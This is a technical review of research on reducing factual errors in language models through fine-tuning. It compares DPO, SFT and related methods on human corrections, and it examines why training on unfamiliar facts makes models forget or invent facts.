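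DPO also rewards only the gap between the correction and the error, not the correction's own probability. Suppose training takes Warsaw from 0.3 to 0.2 and Kraków from 0.5 to 0.05. The loss on the city name alone falls to about 0.33, even though the model is now less likely to write Warsaw. The probability both cities lost has gone to other words, including other wrong cities. This may be why DPO could break down completely on pairs one edit apart, as CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*.

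### Corrected image descriptions

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied preference training to human corrections of a vision-language model's answers about images. The errors were answers that didn't match the image, so the study doesn't show what happens when a chat model recalls facts from memory.

Annotators corrected the answers that a 13-billion-parameter model called Muffin gave to about 1,400 prompts. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Of the corrections, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

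Yu and colleagues gave each token in a changed segment five times the weight of an unchanged one, so that more of the training signal came from the edits. If one token in ten has changed, the changed tokens' share of the total weight rises from 10% to 36%. Yu and colleagues also divided each answer's score by its total weight so that longer answers would not score higher.

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned the final model on VQAv2, a human-labelled set of short questions about images, and stopped cropping training images, since a crop can remove an object that the text mentions. The table shows the share of answers in which people found each kind of hallucination, on a test of 146 prompts.

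| Training of Muffin | Any kind | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.7% | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% |
| Short questions only | 65.1% | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| Short questions and corrections, ordinary DPO | 57.5% | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Short questions and corrections, weighted DPO | 55.5% | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% |

The paper's headline figure, a 34.8% reduction, applies only to objects. Counting hallucinations of any kind, the number of flawed answers out of 146 fell by 28, or 26%. Half of that drop came from the short questions, which involved no corrections. Ordinary DPO on the corrections accounted for another 11 answers and the extra weighting for three, too few to show that the weighting helped. The corrections do seem to have reduced object errors, which the short questions left unchanged. On a separate automatic test of object errors in long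 descriptions, the share of flawed answers fell from 50.5% to 12.2%.

Yu and colleagues also trained a model on 2,200 human rankings of whole answers from another project, LLaVA-RLHF, instead of their own corrections. It hallucinated about as often as a model trained on just 200 corrections. A correction shows which words were wrong and what should replace them, whereas a ranking only shows that one answer is better overall, and that answer may still contain errors. However, LLaVA-RLHF was built around a different model, so the type of feedback was not the only difference.

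The hallucination rate kept falling as Yu and colleagues added corrections, up to the full 1,400. They expected more data to help further but did not test this. The same data and method helped a second model, LLaVA, much less, reducing its hallucination rate by only 5.9% in relative terms. This may be because the corrections addressed Muffin's mistakes, not LLaVA's.

The effect on helpfulness was mixed. Automatic scores rose for informativeness (33.4 to 40.0) and conversation (89.3 to 93.1), but fell for detailed description (79.7 to 75.3) and complex reasoning (97.7 to 91.6). GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per answer as the trained model, so part of the improvement may come from the trained model saying less.

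Yu and colleagues did not compare DPO with SFT on the corrected answers, so their results cannot show how much the rejected drafts contributed. They also tried SFT on 1,200 image descriptions written by GPT-4V. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and 75.3% of its answers contained hallucinations, a slightly higher share than for the original Muffin.

### SFT and preference training on the same edits

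Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, made the missing comparison using text. Clinicians and scribes had edited summaries that an AI product drafted from doctor-patient conversations. The training set contained 1,279 short summaries with their edited versions.

Alongside SFT and DPO, the researchers tested their own method, SALT, which lines up the draft and the edited text word by word. For words that the editor kept or added, it uses the normal SFT loss, −log *p*. For words that the editor removed, it uses −log(1 − *p*), which is large when the model gives the word a high probability. If "patient takes one aspirin daily" becomes "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", SALT lowers the probability of "takes", "one" and "daily" but not of "patient" or "aspirin".

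The table shows how closely the output of GPT-2, a very small model with 117 million parameters, matched the clinicians' edited summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of words, and METEOR is another measure of overlap.

| Training of GPT-2 | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.381 | 0.203 | 0.292 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.379 | 0.210 | 0.301 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.372 | 0.191 | 0.291 |
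| SALT | 0.394 | 0.215 | 0.320 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that DPO beat SFT, but it did so at only one setting of β and on two of the three measures. SALT was best on all three. They attribute this to DPO penalising the whole draft, although most of its words also appear in the edited version.

None of these scores measures factuality or fluency. The study came closest to measuring factuality in a test that counted the medical concepts T5 models produced. Compared with SFT, SALT produced 7% more of the concepts that editors had added but only 1% fewer of those they had removed. So marking the removed words as wrong did little to stop the model from repeating the concepts they expressed.

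SALT also did slightly less damage to what the model had learned before. On the original type of summary, a score for overlap in medical concepts fell from 49.0 to 46.5 after SFT on the edits and to 47.1 after SALT. Mixing in older examples and applying SALT to them too raised the score to 48.7.

A newer comparison found a much larger advantage for preference training. CH-Wang and colleagues had people mark the passages they disliked in 277 answers that the chat model Llama 3.1 8B gave to questions about supplied documents. The model then rewrote those passages itself, so the training text was model-written. Other people chose between the trained models' answers, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, the kind used in chess.

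SFT on the rewritten answers barely changed the rating (1377, compared with 1383 for the original model). Adding preference training on pairs of original and rewritten answers raised it to 1612, which means people would prefer this model's answer to the original model's about 79% of the time. Making pairs from every intermediate rewrite gave 1634, while training on ordinary rankings of two answers gave 1465. SFT may have had little effect because the model had written the targets and already assigned them high probability. The best results used a variant of DPO designed for similar answers. The ratings reflect overall quality, and many of the complaints behind the edits were not about factual accuracy.

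Preference training also improved factuality ratings for medical summaries, though with model-made data. In *SYNFAC-EDIT*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 insert errors into doctors' discharge instructions and paired the altered versions with the originals. Medical students compared summaries from models trained on these pairs, using DPO or SALT, with summaries from a Llama 2 7B model trained by SFT on the originals. For factual accuracy, they preferred the DPO model's summaries 60% of the time and the SALT model's 74% of the time.

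When GPT-4 instead corrected drafts from a weaker model, Llama 2 performed much worse than the SFT version. SYNFAC-EDIT suggests that the corrections were too simple for Llama 2 to learn from. They may also have been bad, since experts who checked ten examples preferred GPT-4's corrected summary to the draft only 27% of the time. When the draft is better than the correction, preference training pushes the model away from the better text.

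SFT may still be useful as a first step. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO learns little from corrections the model would almost never write. Suppose training raises a correction's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand and leaves the draft's unchanged. With β at 0.5, DPO's weight on further updates falls from 0.5 to about 0.03, although the model will still hardly ever produce the correction. SFT keeps raising the correction's probability until the model is likely to produce it.

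Yang and colleagues therefore ran SFT on the corrections first, then used the resulting model as the frozen copy for DPO. This reduced hallucinations more than DPO alone when they trained on 4,800 examples about images, corrected by GPT-4V. The SFT data also included reference answers, which may have contributed to the larger reduction.

### Pairs labelled without annotators

In 2023, Tian and colleagues introduced FactTune, a method that doesn't need people to label or correct answers. They sampled several answers to each prompt from a small Llama model and scored them automatically. One version used FActScore, and the other used how consistently the model answered when asked about each claim repeatedly. The higher-scoring answer in each pair became the preferred one, though it could still contain errors because the method didn't correct it.

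The training prompts asked for biographies of 296 people, and the test used 59 others. After SFT, Llama 2 7B averaged 12.2 true and 5.2 false claims per biography. After training with FActScore labels, it averaged 17.1 true and 2.0 false. Because true claims increased, shorter biographies can't explain the drop in false ones. On questions about medical conditions not covered in training, false claims fell from 6.8 to 3.5 per answer and true ones rose slightly. Human fact-checkers confirmed large gains for the older Llama 1, whose accuracy on biographies rose from 58% to 85%.

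The gains were smaller when Tian and colleagues started with the chat version of Llama 2. False claims fell from 6.4 to 4.1 per biography but only from 5.5 to 5.3 per medical answer. GPT-4 also judged the FactTune version of Llama 1 less conversational than the SFT version in 31 of 40 cases, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order.

### When a pair rewards style as well as truth

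DPO makes everything that distinguishes the preferred answer more likely, including its length, tone and confidence, regardless of why it was preferred. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking for the capital of Australia. A judge might prefer a fluent sentence naming Sydney to the single word "Canberra". Training on that pair would teach the model the wrong answer along with the style.

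F-DPO starts with general preference pairs judged by people and models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labels each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. When exactly one answer is factual, it subtracts a constant, usually 100, from the gap between the two answers' scores in the DPO loss. The loss then stays high until the gap is very large, so training keeps updating the model on these pairs at nearly full strength.

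Chaduvula and colleagues also had a model insert two or three errors into correct answers while keeping them fluent and confident. This reverses the order of human correction, because the correct answer comes first. The two answers in each pair have much the same style, so the main difference to learn from is their accuracy.

On held-out prompts, ordinary DPO increased the hallucination rate of five of the seven chat models tested, while F-DPO reduced it for six. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 7.2% before training, 8.0% after DPO and 0.8% after F-DPO. Swapping the misordered pairs lowered the rate after ordinary DPO to 3.6%, which suggests the labels were a large part of the problem. But GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged these answers, so the models may have learned its particular standards.

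TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is an out-of-distribution test with fixed answers. The accuracy column shows how often Qwen2.5-14B gave the one true option a higher probability than any false option. The last column shows how closely its written answers matched truthful reference answers.

| Training of Qwen2.5-14B | Accuracy | Similarity of written answers |
|---|---|---|
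| None | 0.500 | 0.315 |
| SFT | 0.371 | 0.363 |
| SFT on factual answers only | 0.393 | 0.383 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.472 | 0.318 |
| F-DPO | 0.585 | 0.306 |

F-DPO raised accuracy from 0.500 to 0.585, or about 42 more correct answers out of 500. Ordinary DPO lowered it to 0.472, a loss of 14 correct answers that could be due to chance. SFT lowered accuracy much more, even when every target was labelled factual. Training the model to imitate true answers evidently did not teach it to rank them above plausible false ones.

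The multiple-choice format favours F-DPO because it compares the probabilities of true and false answers, which is almost exactly what F-DPO trains. The evidence for written answers is weaker. F-DPO's answers shared slightly fewer words with the reference answers than the original model's did, though word overlap is a poor measure of truth. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, Qwen2.5-14B's automatic factuality score fell only from 8.88 to 8.83 out of 10, and its helpfulness score stayed at 8.50.

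Human corrections avoid some of this confusion because they leave most of the text unchanged, but they can also introduce differences unrelated to factual accuracy. Yao and colleagues warn that an edit may reflect a clinician's personal preference instead of an error. If annotators mostly delete false claims, the preferred answer will usually be the shorter one.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-HAT*, used corrections made by GPT-4 Turbo to train a 4-billion-parameter chat model to answer from supplied documents, and its answers became shorter. To counter this, they deleted one random sentence from each of a set of corrected answers and used the shortened copies as rejected answers. These made up 4,551 of their 19,721 training pairs. Human raters found hallucinations in 25.7% of the final model's answers, down from 34.4%. The raters preferred the final model's answers in 40.8% of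 comparisons and the original model's in 33.2%.

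## Why training on true but unfamiliar facts can increase errors

When an annotator replaces a false claim with a true one, the correction may contain a fact that the model never learned. Several experiments have found that training a model on unfamiliar facts makes it worse at recalling facts it had already learned, even though the new facts are true.

In this section, "hallucination" usually means a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. The term normally also covers wrong answers to questions the model could never answer. The experiments used short questions and answers built from databases, invented biographies or model-written instructions, not human corrections.

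### Grading what a model knows

To study the effect of unfamiliar facts, researchers first have to find out which facts a model knows. A model may answer a question correctly after one prompt and wrongly after another, so Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked each question many times, each time after a different random set of example questions and answers. They then sorted the facts into four grades.

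In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used the same grades for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, which they questioned in 20 rounds. The last column shows how 3,530 of their questions were distributed across the grades.

| Grade | Result of repeated questioning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The model's most probable answer is right every time | 46.6% |
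| Maybe known | The most probable answer is right some of the time | 32.4% |
| Weakly known | The most probable answer is never right, but random sampling sometimes produces the right one | 5.3% |
| Unknown | The model never gives the right answer | 15.8% |

These shares are not typical of the questions people ask chat models. Kaplan and colleagues chose four types of question, such as which country a place is in, partly because the model knew many of the answers well. The grades measure what a model can recall, which may be less than what its parameters store.

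### What happened as the share of unknown facts grew

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on equal-sized training sets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, its wrong answers to other questions increased roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned.

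The model learned unknown facts late in training, so stopping early avoided most of the increase in errors. This timing matters for corrections because developers often go through their fine-tuning data only a few times.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". With this change, longer training did not reduce accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer. So the harm came from the unfamiliar answers, not from the difficult questions themselves.

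### Learning 8,000 unknown facts

Kaplan and colleagues used only the two extreme grades, which gives a cleaner comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known facts of the same types. The test facts were not in the fine-tuning data, so a fall in accuracy on them meant the model could no longer recall facts it used to know.

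During the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell to 78%. The decline levelled off once the model had learned nearly all the unknown facts it would learn.

When the researchers trained the model on the known facts alone, held-out accuracy stayed stable and ended at 96%, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the loss of accuracy. Two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ended at about 85% accuracy when trained with the unknown facts and 95% to 97% without them.

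Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely. On facts graded "maybe known", the small model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%. People probably ask chat models about many facts of this kind, so a test limited to facts the model knows well may understate the loss.

When the model was trained only on highly known facts, its accuracy on weakly known facts fell from about 16% to below 5%, while the mixed training left it at about 14%. Gekhman and colleagues also got better overall results from training on "maybe known" facts than from training on highly known ones alone. A developer who keeps only the most familiar facts could make the model worse at recalling less familiar ones.

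### Self-distillation and frozen layers

Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts while penalising changes to its other predictions. They trained the model on the known facts for one pass, so that it learned the format, and kept a frozen copy. They then trained on both sets of facts with an extra term in the loss. For one example with *T* tokens, it is

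$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\left(q_t^{(\tau)} \,\|\, p_t^{(\tau)}\right)$$

Here *q* is the frozen copy's probability for each possible token, and *p* is the probability from the model in training. The KL divergence measures how far apart these two sets of probabilities are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

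The divergence is zero when the frozen copy and the trained model give identical probabilities. Suppose the frozen copy gives Italy 0.8, Greece 0.1 and Spain 0.1 when asked which country Naples is in. If training changes these to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.39. The weight λ, set to 1, controls how much the divergence counts relative to the ordinary loss. The temperature τ, set to 0.5, squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one before the comparison, which gives more weight to the most likely tokens.

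The other remedy is to update only the model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. The remaining parameters, mostly in the feed-forward layers that process each token separately, stay frozen. Earlier research had suggested that the feed-forward layers store much of a model's factual knowledge.

| Training of Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts still right |
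|---|---|---|
| Known facts only, all parameters | None in training | 95.8% |
| Both sets, all parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Both sets, feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Both sets, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Both sets, self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Self-distillation reduced the loss from about 15 points to two, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Attention-only training avoided the loss because the model learned hardly any new facts. The model still learned to answer in the right format, with 94.6% accuracy on the known facts in the training set.

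The evidence for attention-only training is less consistent than the table suggests. According to an appendix to the paper, updating a single part of the attention block prevents forgetting, but updating the whole block does not. That contradicts the paper's results for the small model, where updating the whole block worked as well as updating any one part.

Methods that limit changes to the parameters helped much less. Kaplan and colleagues tried four, including LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and held-out accuracy ended between 80% and 83%. Changes in the model's predictions seem to matter more than changes in its parameters. In a separate test with invented places, penalising changes to the predictions for only the 76 most likely tokens at each position worked about as well as penalising changes for all tokens, whereas using 76 random tokens had no effect.

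### A test on ordinary instructions

Fine-tuning data for chat models rarely consist of bare facts, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. They used Llama 3.3 70B to pick out the examples that contained facts and turn those facts into test questions. They kept 229 questions about highly known facts to measure forgetting. They also had Llama compare the trained model's answers to 200 general requests with reference answers, and measured how often it chose the trained model's.

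| Training | Answers preferred | Known facts right at the end | Fall from the highest accuracy in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | Not applicable |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | 7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | 1.7 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | 0.9 points |

Both remedies preserved more facts than ordinary SFT, and self-distillation did so with no visible loss in answer quality. But ordinary SFT caused much less forgetting than the headline figure of 7.4 points, which compares the end of training with the best of many noisy measurements. From its starting score, the model trained by ordinary SFT lost 2.6 points, or six questions out of 229, which could easily be chance.

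With ordinary SFT, accuracy rose to 86.9% after three passes through the data, then dropped to 80.3% after the fourth. Stopping one pass earlier would have avoided most of the forgetting without extra computing, although answers to general requests were best after the fourth pass.

### Learned guessing

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why unfamiliar facts increase errors. The oldest is that the model learns to guess. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, a technology news site. Suppose the training data include a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the model saw the title in pre-training, it learns from this example to report what it knows, but if it didn't, it learns to make up answers, even though the answer in the example is true.

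Schulman pointed out that people who write training answers usually can't tell what the model knows. The same problem arises when a stronger model writes the answers. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, as in the Alpaca approach, would learn to follow instructions but also hallucinate more often.

Leo Gao had made a more general version of the argument in 2021, in the essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. A person who writes a demonstration often has information that the model lacks. If *h* stands for that missing information, a model that imitates the person's text *x* as well as it can will give it the probability

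$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

This is equivalent to picking a value of *h* (the title, in the film example) at random, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each one, and then writing as if that value were established. The model copies the person's confidence without having the person's knowledge, and nothing in its answer shows that the knowledge is missing.

The usual way of scoring models may preserve the habit of guessing after it forms. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". If each wrong answer lost *c* points, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above *c*/(1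 + *c*), which is 50% when *c* is 1.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Incentives to guess can explain why a model invents answers like these, but not why it would stop giving correct answers that it used to know.

Gekhman and colleagues favoured the explanation that the model had learned to guess. Training on unknown facts also reduced accuracy on types of question absent from the training data. A model that had learned new facts about where places are could get worse at naming who founded a company. This looks more like a change in general behaviour than a mix-up between particular facts.

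### Limited capacity and interference

The second explanation is that a model has limited parameters for storing facts, so new facts replace old ones. If this were the cause, the model should forget more old facts as it learns more new ones, and the subject of the new facts should make little difference.

Kaplan and colleagues favour a third explanation, interference. A model represents each name as a long list of numbers, and similar names have similar lists. When training changes the model's answer for one name, it also shifts the answers for similar names. After learning that an invented town called Bergadena is in Greece, the model may become more likely to place Milan there.

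The researchers describe this with a simplified model of memory. In one training step on Bergadena, Milan's score for a possible answer *y* changes by approximately

$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

The *k* terms are the lists of numbers for the two names, the *u* terms are the lists for the answers, and *ū* is the average of the answer lists, weighted by the model's current predictions. The angle brackets show how closely two lists point in the same direction, and η is the size of the training step. If the lists for Bergadena and Milan point in perpendicular directions, the last factor is zero and Milan's scores don't change.

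The model gets Milan wrong only when another country's score exceeds Italy's. Suppose Italy leads Greece by 1 point, and each new Greek town raises Greece's score by 0.1 times the town's similarity to Milan. Greece would overtake Italy after 15 towns with a similarity of 0.7, but it would take more than 100 with a similarity of 0.1. A smaller lead would take fewer towns to overturn, which fits the heavier losses among "maybe known" facts.

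### Invented towns and random identifiers

These explanations lead to different predictions about facts whose subjects resemble nothing the model knows. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with made-up places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The questions and training were otherwise the same, and the model learned every new fact in both cases.

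When the new facts used name-like places, accuracy on real places fell by several points after training on 1,000 facts and by 39 points after a million. When they used random identifiers instead, accuracy fell by no more than four points, even after a million facts. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or random codes made little difference. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with name-like places and by about four with identifiers.

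Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. Before training, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each set was to that of real cities, on a scale where 1 means identical. They then taught the model 10,000 facts from each set.

| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
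|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Pieces of real names only | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A shortage of capacity doesn't easily explain this result, since a million facts about places with random identifiers should need at least as much capacity as a million about name-like places. The result also counts against the simplest form of learned guessing. Both sets gave the model the same amount of practice at answering questions whose answers it couldn't have known, but only the name-like places did much harm.

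The researchers also found signs of interference inside the model. As it learned the name-like places, its representations of real places drifted about 11% from where they started. The drift stopped at about 5% with random identifiers, and self-distillation on name-like places also kept it near 5%.

The theory predicts which names will do more harm but not how much. Similarity rises by only slightly more than 50% between the top and bottom rows of the table, while the loss increases fivefold. The derivation also assumes that the representations of names stay fixed during training, but the researchers' own measurements show that they change.

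### What the identifiers leave open

A more specific kind of guessing could still produce the same pattern. The model may learn to guess about things that look like places. Because Loc_fcfb46ee does not look like a place, a habit learned from such identifiers might never affect questions about Milan. The intermediate names also fit this explanation, since a habit learned on one set of names would carry over most strongly to similar names.

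More importantly, the test covered only places the model already knew. Schulman's argument is mainly about whether a model admits it when it doesn't know the answer. Interference could be the main reason models forget facts, while learned guessing could be why they invent answers instead of admitting ignorance. Kaplan and colleagues themselves note that the explanations can be true together.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found another way the damage spreads. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. They further pre-trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of them, which made those facts known, and left the other 1,000 people unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about these people, usually for three passes.

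When all the training facts of one type, such as universities, were unknown to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half, and its accuracy on real-world questions also fell. As accuracy fell, the model's attention to the person's name when producing the answer decreased. When Dang and colleagues penalised changes to the output of the attention layers, accuracy fell less on both sets of questions, which suggests that the shift in attention was partly responsible.

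Dang and colleagues then varied the wording and meaning of the test questions. Training on unknown facts lowered accuracy by 25.6% on the same kind of question, 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording. Shared wording could therefore explain some of the errors on new types of question that Gekhman and colleagues attributed to guessing.

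But wording alone can't explain the errors either. Kaplan and colleagues used the same question for random identifiers and real places, and training on the identifiers did little harm. Perhaps random strings are so unusual that the model treats questions about them as a separate case. No experiment has yet varied the names, the wording and whether the model can answer "I don't know" together.

### What this means for corrections

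Neither Kaplan and colleagues nor Dang and colleagues trained a model on human corrections, so applying their results to corrections is an inference. Replacing a false claim with a fact the model does not know is training on an unknown fact. If the model knows the fact but made a slip, as it might when it writes Kraków for Warsaw, the replacement is training on a known fact and should be safe. Deleting the claim adds no fact. Replacing it with an admission of ignorance resembles the "I don't know" answers that prevented the damage in the 2024 experiment, though too many would cause needless refusals.

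Developers cannot tell from the draft alone whether an error was a slip or a gap in knowledge. They could find out by turning each replaced claim into a question and asking the original model repeatedly, as Gekhman and colleagues did. This takes computing time but no further work from annotators.

The damage from corrections may well be smaller than in these experiments. Half of the facts in the main experiment by Kaplan and colleagues were unknown to the model. By contrast, an annotator might replace two of the 20 claims in an answer, and if the model already knows one of the replacements, only 5% of the claims are unfamiliar. Developers would also normally stop training long before the model had memorised nearly every new fact. Corrections that the model can copy from its input, as in LaMDA's revision task, avoid the problem.

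However, corrections may concentrate unfamiliar facts where they do the most harm. Many corrections will concern obscure people and places, whose names resemble those of better-known ones, and the experiments with invented towns suggest that similar names interfere most. Dang and colleagues found that a small number of unknown facts did little harm when the training data kept known facts of the same type, but severe harm when it didn't. If developers train only on answers that needed correction, and most of the corrected birthplaces are obscure, the training data will contain few familiar birthplaces to balance them.

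This is another reason to include answers that needed no correction, and Dang and colleagues' results suggest putting some of them last. They trained a model on unknown facts and then finished with known ones, which made up 20% of the data. The model was almost as accurate as one trained only on known facts, and clearly more accurate than one trained on the same examples shuffled together. Finishing with just 5% known facts also helped. The benefit extended to types of fact that the final examples did not cover, so it did not come only from reminding the model of particular answers.

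The remedies that Kaplan and colleagues tested would need care with corrections. Updating only the attention layers might give the model a more cautious style, but would probably teach it few of the annotators' replacement facts. Self-distillation could preserve the error as well as the knowledge, because the frozen copy of the model still gives the false claim a high probability and the extra loss term penalises moving away from that copy's predictions. In the main experiment, the model had learned 93% of the new facts after 50 passes through the data, despite this penalty, but a shorter run on corrections might leave the old mistakes in place. One option would be to apply the penalty only to text that the annotator left unchanged.

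## Verified text compared with the model's own claims as training data

The experiments on unfamiliar facts mostly used questions with one short answer. Chat models also write long answers, which can mix well-learned facts with made-up details. For such answers, two studies compared training on accurate text from an outside source with training on text the model generated from memory. Neither used human corrections. Both got better results with the model's own text, even when it contained errors.

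### Training on more accurate biographies

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had the base version of Llama 2 7B write ten biographies of each of 495 people from memory, and another ten with Wikipedia passages in its prompt. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set, leaving the passages out of the training prompts. Both copies wrote biographies of 183 other people from memory.

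The researchers also trained two copies with DPO. For the first, both biographies in each pair came from memory, and the preferred biography had the higher FActScore. For the second, the preferred biography drew on the passages and the rejected one came from memory.

| Source of the biographies | FActScore | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
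| Base model, with Wikipedia passages | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| After SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| After SFT on biographies with passages | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| After DPO, both biographies from memory | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| After DPO, preferred biography with passages | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

SFT on the more accurate biographies produced a slightly less accurate model. The two-point gap, measured on 183 people, could be due to chance, but the DPO result is much clearer. When the preferred biographies drew on the passages, the model made 11 more false claims per biography after DPO than after SFT on the same kind of text, and slightly fewer true ones.

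Lin and colleagues suggest that the passages contained facts the model did not know. Unlike LaMDA in its revision task, the model had no source to copy these details from, and it may have learned to make them up.

### Using the model's own answers to factual requests

FLAME applies this finding to general chat training. Lin and colleagues took 3,200 requests with human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. They used a language model to check whether answering each request required knowledge from Wikipedia. It classified 1,013 as factual, including one for a brief history of coffee. The others, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, kept their human answers.

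For each factual request, the base version of Llama 2 70B wrote ten new answers after seeing five similar requests with human answers. Nobody removed the errors from these answers. The table compares three versions of the model after SFT. The second column shows how often an automatic judge preferred each version's answers to general requests over those of the version trained only on human answers.

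| Training answers | Preferred on general requests | FActScore on biographies | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 50.0% | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Model's own only | 48.1% | 48.5% | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| Model's own for factual requests, human for the rest | 51.2% | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 |

Mixing the two sources cut false claims by 27% and true ones by only 6%, with no loss on general requests. The gain was smaller on 241 factual requests from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 38.6% to 41.4%. On 141 factual prompts from FAVABench, the score stayed at about 54%, and the answers contained fewer true and false claims.

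The base model scored 53.1% on biographies when its prompt included five examples, higher than any of the fine-tuned versions, though it also wrote fewer claims. So training on the model's own answers reduced accuracy less than training on human ones, but did not raise it above the base model's.

FLAME also changes the DPO stage by adding preference pairs ranked by an automatic fact-checker. After both stages, the model scored 47.9% on biographies, compared with 42.3% after standard training. True claims rose from 24.6 to 25.9 per biography and false ones fell from 35.0 to 28.5. Using the model's own answers for SFT, followed by ordinary DPO, accounted for 4.0 points of the 5.6-point gain on biographies, but only about a third of the gain on the other two test sets.

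Two examples suggest how the FLAME model avoided errors. It wrote a relatively short biography of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, while the model with standard training wrote a detailed one with many mistakes. Both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of the better-known actor Ji Sung. Lin and colleagues report that accuracy fell slightly on two standard tests, from 69.3% to 69.1% on MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and from 59.3% to 58.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

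The gain may not be reliable, since Becker and colleagues found no improvement over ordinary SFT when they applied FLAME's SFT method to a newer model, Qwen 3 4B. One weakness is that the model's own answers include mistakes. In the pilot test, the biographies written from memory contained more false claims than true ones.

### Two sources of text and two ways to filter it

In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering out doubtful claims makes a model's own text more useful as training data. They used the small chat models Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. The training prompts covered 7,207 people, 2,257 book and film plots, and 500 medical terms.

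Each prompt had one text from Wikipedia and ten that the chat model had written. A language model split every text into atomic claims, a filter removed some of them, and another model merged the rest into a paragraph. If no claims remained, the training target became a refusal. A model had therefore reworded even the human-written Wikipedia text.

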